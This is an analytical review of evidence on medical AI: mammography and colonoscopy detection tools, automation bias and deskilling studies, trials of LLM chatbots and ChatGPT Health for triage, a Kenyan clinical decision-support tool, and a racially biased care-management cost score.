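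These studies were observational. Clinics chose whether to buy CAD, so those that had it may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. Still, the reader study had also found extra recalls. A recall means more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, so this is evidence of harm, usually minor, with no extra cancers found to offset it. Researchers were slow to study how radiologists used the tool. As late as 2019, Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker wrote in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* that many studies had measured CAD's accuracy but that research had largely overlooked its introduction into clinics.

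### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how far radiologists would follow a computer that was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

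| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time. Experience reduced this automation bias but did not eliminate it.

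The experiment can't show how often automation bias causes mistakes in a clinic, because the researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong on purpose and the radiologists' answers didn't affect patients. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, on brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect on the experts.

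Doctors can also reject a computer's advice even when it is right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, warns of this tendency, known as algorithmic aversion. Urging radiologists to be more sceptical may therefore prevent some mistakes but cause others.

### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

The MASAI trial tested a current AI system in Sweden's national breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening.

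In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. In *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence for replacing one of the radiologists with the older software. In MASAI, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

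This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If work is measured by the number of readings, about 88% of the mammograms must have each been read by one radiologist instead of two, which halves the work on each.

Such an arrangement could easily miss cancers, because if a low score made the only reader less careful, nobody else would catch the mistake. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

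The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University describes the result as 12% fewer. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about a third lower to almost a fifth higher. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the trial narrowly showed this. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

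The evidence for better detection is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Unlike the old CAD software, the new system helped radiologists find more cancers without causing more false alarms.

It is unclear whether the extra detection helped the women. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published percentages therefore imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups probably had similar numbers of tumours, with more still undetected in the standard group after two years. Some of these will be found at later screenings, when they may be harder to treat. Others may grow so slowly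 that they would never cause harm, and finding them exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish the two kinds, and the trial has not reported deaths from breast cancer.

Even so, MASAI provides evidence that a study of stored mammograms can't. Suppose an AI flags an old mammogram that the original radiologists considered normal. The woman had no biopsy at the time, so it may be impossible to tell whether the AI found an early tumour or raised a false alarm. In MASAI, radiologists could recall such women for further tests. The trial also measured the combined effect of the software, the radiologists' reactions to it and the loss of the second reader. Automation bias probably affected some readings, but not enough to make the AI group's results worse overall.

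The comparison, though, was with two radiologists. In countries such as the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate, and the effect on detection could be different.

### Colonoscopy in trials and in routine use

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the live video and marks possible growths on the screen. Researchers usually judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to later develop or die of bowel cancer.

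Randomised trials have mostly favoured the software. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a pooled analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the detection rate by 20% in relative terms and cut the share of missed adenomas by 55%. Most of the additional adenomas were tiny. Doctors also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are generally harmless.

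Routine use has given less consistent results. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) describes three months of using the software in Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit, with ordinary training and no pressure to improve. Doctors switched it on for 97% of eligible procedures. Their detection rate in screening and surveillance was 40.1%, compared with 41.8% in a matched set of earlier procedures. Five other units without the software showed no significant change either.

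Ladabaum and colleagues suspect the doctors' behaviour may have cancelled out the benefit. The software can only mark growths that appear on camera, and the doctor has to flatten folds and clean the bowel wall to bring them into view. A doctor who trusts the software may do this less thoroughly, or dismiss a growth because the software did not mark it. In the randomised trials, doctors knew what the researchers hoped to find and which procedures used AI, so they may have looked more carefully when it was on.

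This explanation is plausible, but the Stanford study was too small to show that it is needed. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.14 times as high with the software as without it (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). A 20% relative gain on a detection rate of 40% would be an odds ratio of about 1.38, well inside that range. The study found no benefit, but it doesn't contradict the trials as sharply as its title suggests.

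A much larger study has since found a gain in routine care. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 US Veterans Health Administration hospitals and clinics randomly chosen to receive the software with 97 that did not receive it. The data covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. Pooled trials have suggested a gain of about 8 points.

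The lead author told GI & Hepatology News that he had expected weaker doctors to benefit most, but doctors at every starting level improved by a similar amount (*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). Half of the 124 doctors who answered a survey thought the software raised too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its sites.

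Patients benefit only if finding more adenomas prevents cancer. The software did not help the veterans' doctors find more sessile serrated lesions, a flatter type of growth that can also become cancerous. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, the extra adenomas found with the software were mainly tiny, and doctors found about as many advanced ones with it as without it. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. A large European trial is now testing whether it does, Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

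### Whether doctors lose skill

Even a tool that helps while it is on could do harm if doctors become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had joined a trial of detection software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The team compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

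The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study can't establish that AI makes doctors less skilled, although many people read the result as proof of it. The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant. Detection therefore seems to have dropped both with and without AI, as it would if the patients or the working conditions had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures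 in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have rushed. Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether doctors rushed because they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

The drop also varied, from 15.1 points among the five women doctors to 2.9 points, which is within the range of chance, among the 14 men. It was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient did not change.

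Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that experienced doctors' abilities would not have drifted much over the study period. A lapse in attention is more plausible. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was on, and a doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's marks might keep waiting when it is off.

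In a letter about the study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the bowel wall and deciding what to remove. The Polish data can't show whether this is true, and the lower detection rate on AI days doesn't support it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

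If the drop in doctors' detection rates without AI is real, it also affects how to read the earlier trials. In many of them, the same doctors performed colonoscopies with and without AI. In the second period of the Polish study, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures are below the rate before AI was introduced. A trial could therefore report a benefit that came partly from doctors doing worse without AI than they used to. This objection applies much less to the study of US veterans, because its comparison sites did not have the software and its AI sites improved on their own earlier rates. However, the study did not measure how doctors at the AI sites performed with the software off.

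Researchers in Norway followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which, unlike counting adenomas, doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

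| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but their patients were also older by then, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. The experienced doctors did not gain from the software and did not become significantly worse after it was removed. The odds ratio for their final phase was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

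Both results may be correct, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for AI marks might fade once doctors have permanently stopped using the software. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study closer in design to the Polish one, followed one centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection in procedures without AI did not decline. But doctors may have improved with practice over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

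Trainees may be at greater risk than these doctors, because they could depend on the software before they have learned to find growths without it. The Norwegian study is only partly reassuring, because its inexperienced doctors had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, and three of the seven did fewer than 30 in the final phase. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the software off and track detection with and without AI separately. A hospital that records only its overall detection rate could miss a decline in unaided skill for as long as the software keeps working.

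## Chatbots giving medical advice to the public

When someone at home asks a chatbot about a symptom, nobody with medical training checks the reply. A doctor who relies too heavily on software for mammograms or colonoscopies can still recognise some of its mistakes, but a patient often can't.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on a great deal of text to produce written replies. Researchers have mostly tested LLMs' medical knowledge with licensing-exam questions, on which the models now score nearly perfectly. ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

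### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a blood clot in the lungs, and agreed on the right next step for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario's symptoms.

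Participants imagined that they were the patient. They chose one of five next steps, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The conditions they named were marked correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

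The team also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in its chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
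| Participant picks the right next step | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as no better than the control group, but they were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next, which matters more to a patient. About 43% of answers across all groups were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

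Tested without users, the models chose the right next step only 56% of the time on average, so perfect communication between users and models would still have left many people with the wrong advice.

In the study's scenarios, access to a chatbot brought no benefit over an ordinary web search. None of the participants were ill, so the study can't show that chatbots harmed anyone. Someone with real symptoms might question a chatbot more persistently than a volunteer paid £2.25, or might be too frightened to think clearly.

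### Where the information went missing

The table shows that, on average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants then named a relevant condition about half as often as the models had mentioned one in those conversations.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person described stomach pain to Command R+ without giving its location, severity or frequency, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

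The models also made mistakes. Twice, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In another conversation, a model gave someone in Britain an incomplete US phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

The most dangerous example involved a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care to the one who said the headache had come on suddenly, but advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory that conducted the study, told Science News that nobody knows why such subtle changes in wording had such a large effect. The omitted detail was medically important, though, because a sudden start is a well-known warning sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor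 would have asked how the headache began. Even without that detail, a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention because it can also mean meningitis.

Participants who received a good suggestion often failed to choose it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct. They therefore did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

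### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. The models usually passed, but their scores had little connection with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the matching scenario right.

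An exam question avoids both of the problems in the conversations, because its author has already selected the relevant symptoms and described them in medical language, and the model's choice is the final answer. A high score therefore shows that the model has the medical knowledge, but not that it can get the facts from a worried person or explain which of several possibilities matters most.

Developers also test chatbots on simulated patients played by a second LLM. The team tried this with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right next step 57.3% of the time. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or none did, whereas people given the same scenario varied widely.

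The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios would cause trouble. If simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, human participants typically scored only two or three points higher at choosing the next step. For naming conditions, the simulated and human scores were unrelated. A company that relied on simulated patients would have overestimated its chatbot's performance and probably looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

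### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ came out in spring 2024, nearly two years before the study appeared in February 2026. Mahdi argues that better medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the models already had the knowledge and the problem was in their interaction with users. Newer models might ask better questions or give clearer advice, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher test scores will lead to better results with real users.

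More recent models can do well on their own. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave the expected or an acceptable level of urgency in 88.7% of its answers to questions about breathing problems, compared with 82.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 75.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases, 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers and 22% of Grok 4.1's were not urgent enough.

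Small changes to a question can still cause mistakes. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), describes a study in which researchers automatically rewrote medical questions. Adding an irrelevant detail of the kind patients often mention, such as a father's recent heart attack in a question about a rash, frequently led models with high exam scores to a wrong answer.

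These tests measure models without lay users, and tests of that kind failed to predict the Oxford results. They therefore don't show that the gap between how well models do on exams and how well they work when the public uses them has narrowed.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers health questions and can recommend how soon to see a clinician. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested these recommendations, known as triage, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

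The team, mostly from Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 cases. Each had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, which produced 960 messages. In each message, they asked for one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

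ChatGPT Health did best on cases of medium urgency. In non-urgent cases, 83 of 128 replies recommended more care than necessary, usually a routine appointment. In emergencies, 33 of 64 replies (52%) told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

Headlines used the 52% figure, and Medical Brief misreported it as more than half of all cases. But the 64 emergency replies covered only two illnesses. For a severe asthma attack, 28 of 32 replies were not urgent enough, compared with 5 of 32 for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The team separately tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and all 128 replies were urgent enough. Including these would cut the rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The 52% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of real emergencies the tool would miss.

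The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues does show a serious weakness in at least one chatbot, ChatGPT Health. An asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one reply, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool recognises classic emergencies but performs poorly when the danger depends on how the illness is likely to develop.

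The misleading remarks had a smaller effect. In borderline cases, where doctors might reasonably choose either of two levels, such a remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable.

The most worrying inconsistency was in how ChatGPT Health responded to suicidal thoughts. It can display a banner with a link to a crisis line, but did so for only 4 of 14 messages about such thoughts. In one case, the banner appeared in all 16 variants, but in none of them after the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the risk. Unlike the triage result, this finding does not depend on how the researchers asked for a level of urgency, because it is based only on whether the banner appeared.

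### How much the answer format matters

The test required ChatGPT Health to choose a letter from A to D and not ask questions. People don't normally ask a chatbot to answer this way. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated whether these rules had caused the failures. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

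Their first experiment suggested that the answer format was largely responsible for the errors. On their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended it when choosing a letter but did in all 25 free answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

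The researchers then ran the original 60 cases through six models, and the pattern reversed. A doctor checked that the rewritten, patient-style messages kept the same medical facts.

| Emergency cases | Format | Replies not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, original emergencies | Original form, choice of four levels | 52% |
| ChatGPT Health, textbook emergencies | Original form, choice of four levels | 0% |
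| Six general models, original emergencies | Original form, choice of four levels | 17% |
| Six general models, original emergencies | Patient-style message, choice of four levels | 21% |
| Six general models, original emergencies | Patient-style message, free answer | 50% |

The 52% and 17% figures are not directly comparable because the second test used only one of the 16 variants of each case. On that variant alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency texts.

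The 50% is also less alarming than it looks, because every free answer in that half told the patient to get care the same day. The four-level scale has no same-day option, so the scoring put these answers in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many of the free answers also made emergency care conditional on something the patient should check or report. This is sensible in a conversation, but it leaves the final decision to the user, and participants in the Oxford study often made that decision badly.

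Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that a single percentage from a test like this is weak evidence of how a chatbot performs in general. They don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, and they didn't test whether a real person with asthma would have gone to hospital.

### A tool for clinicians in Nairobi

GPT-4o, one of the models that failed to help the public in Oxford's study, had better results in Kenya when trained staff used it. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes using instructions based on Kenyan guidelines.

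The software checks each part of the record in the background as the officer finishes it, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, so the officer doesn't have to ask for help. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision. Because the officer has already questioned and examined the patient, the model receives much better information than most people at home would give it.

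In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied almost 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen about half of its clinicians to receive the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer for every 14 visits.

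These ratings depend on what clinicians wrote down. AI Consult prompted them to write longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, chose the physician raters and helped with the analysis, and seven of its staff were co-authors. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far OpenAI's involvement could have biased the result, but they aren't a substitute for an independent trial.

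### Getting staff to use it

Penda had to do a lot of work before the tool made much difference. An earlier version ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In testing the new version, engineers found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another. Red alerts also appeared too often for missing details in a patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts to prevent alert fatigue. After launch, the software became so slow that its advice often arrived too late, and engineers had to rewrite part of the code.

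Clinicians still left many problems uncorrected. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software ran in silent mode. Penda then appointed a colleague at each clinic to coach the others and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. It also asked them to write their notes before the patient went to collect medicine, because a warning about a prescription is of little use afterwards. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The AI group had 4% fewer treatment errors than the comparison group in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% fewer in the main period.

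The tool also took up time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it.

One patient died in each group after a visit in which AI Consult had produced red alerts. In the comparison group, a young adult had chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and the clinician could not see the alerts. In the AI group, an infant had low oxygen at a visit during the study's first month, when red alerts did not always appear on screen. Korom and colleagues judged that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths. They found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

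### Whether Penda's patients did better

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The team came mainly from research institutes in Kenya and Britain and included Penda staff but nobody from OpenAI.

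Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. The trial did not establish a benefit, though a modest one remains possible. Only about 2% of treatments failed, so even a useful tool would have had few failures to prevent.

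As in the first study, experts gave better ratings to the notes of clinicians who had AI Consult, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a press release, puts this finding in its headline. But the trial found no improvement in several decisions assessed separately. Among feverish patients in the antibiotic analysis, 42% received correct treatment in the AI group and 46% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure also did not clearly differ between the groups.

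Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered most of these decisions unjustified, so patients may have missed some of the benefit of good advice. They found no link between the tool and any of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the trial.

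## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of need

Health systems use predictive software to decide who gets extra help, as well as to diagnose disease. Care-management programmes, for example, offer people with several serious illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so they can take only a small share of patients, and health systems want to choose those who would benefit most.

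Predicting who will benefit from a care-management programme is hard because nobody can observe how the same patient would do both with and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers build software to find them. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring roughly 200 million people a year in the United States by 2019. One of the most widely used was Impact Pro, from Optum, the services arm of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. It accurately predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they would be.

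### Equal scores, unequal health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the score at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had data that outsiders can rarely get for a commercial algorithm, including its inputs, its scores and the quantity it was trained to predict. They also had the patients' later medical records and bills. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reports that they came across the problem during routine checks.

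The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it sent information to their primary care doctor and asked whether the patient might benefit.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Measurements that don't depend on a doctor recording a diagnosis also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney disease and anaemia.

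Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so a simple count would not have revealed the gap in health and might have suggested that they were getting more than their share. To estimate their share without that gap, the team ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share above the threshold rose to 46.5%.

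That widely quoted figure comes from a simulation, not from a working replacement for the score. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, information no software could have in advance. It also covered the patients identified automatically, not the people who eventually joined the programme.

### Why the score passed validation

Optum had trained the model on a proxy label, total medical spending in the following year. Spending is convenient because insurers record it for everyone, and sicker people usually cost more. Epic similarly trained its first sepsis model on billing codes, and developers of child-protection scores also have to use official records as a proxy for the harm they want to prevent.

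Judged on spending, the score worked well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A score *R* is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome *Y* if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. This was roughly true when *Y* was cost and false when *Y* was illness.

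The score could not accurately predict both cost and need, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. Among those with the same specific conditions, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had fewer specialist visits and less inpatient surgery, but more emergency care and dialysis.

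Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, as well as discrimination and distrust of doctors. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

Suppose a care-management programme selects patients using a score that ignores race. Anna and Ruth each have four chronic conditions. Anna sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $3,500 per condition, or $14,000 a year. Ruth can't easily leave work for appointments, so her care costs $2,800 per condition, or $11,200 a year. The software uses last year's bills to predict next year's costs, and correctly predicts the same amounts. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $14,000, Anna gets a place, but Ruth would need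 a fifth condition to qualify.

Both predictions would count as correct in a validation study. If more Black patients are in Ruth's position, those who reach the threshold will be sicker on average than the White patients who reach it. Testing the score at another hospital, or silently on live data, would not expose the problem if the researchers compared its predictions with spending. The pneumonia model trained on survival with hospital care had the same weakness.

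### Other labels, same data

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%, using data held back from training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
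|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differed only modestly in how much cost and illness they captured, but the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the third model as with the first. A developer who compared the models only on accuracy could have chosen any of them without noticing this difference.

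Optum's score came from national data, while the new cost model was fitted to this hospital's own spending. The new model's top group was 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for Optum's. Local tuning can help when a model performs poorly at a new site, but here it seems to have made the imbalance worse. Spending was the wrong label, and a model that fits it better also reproduces local differences in spending more closely.

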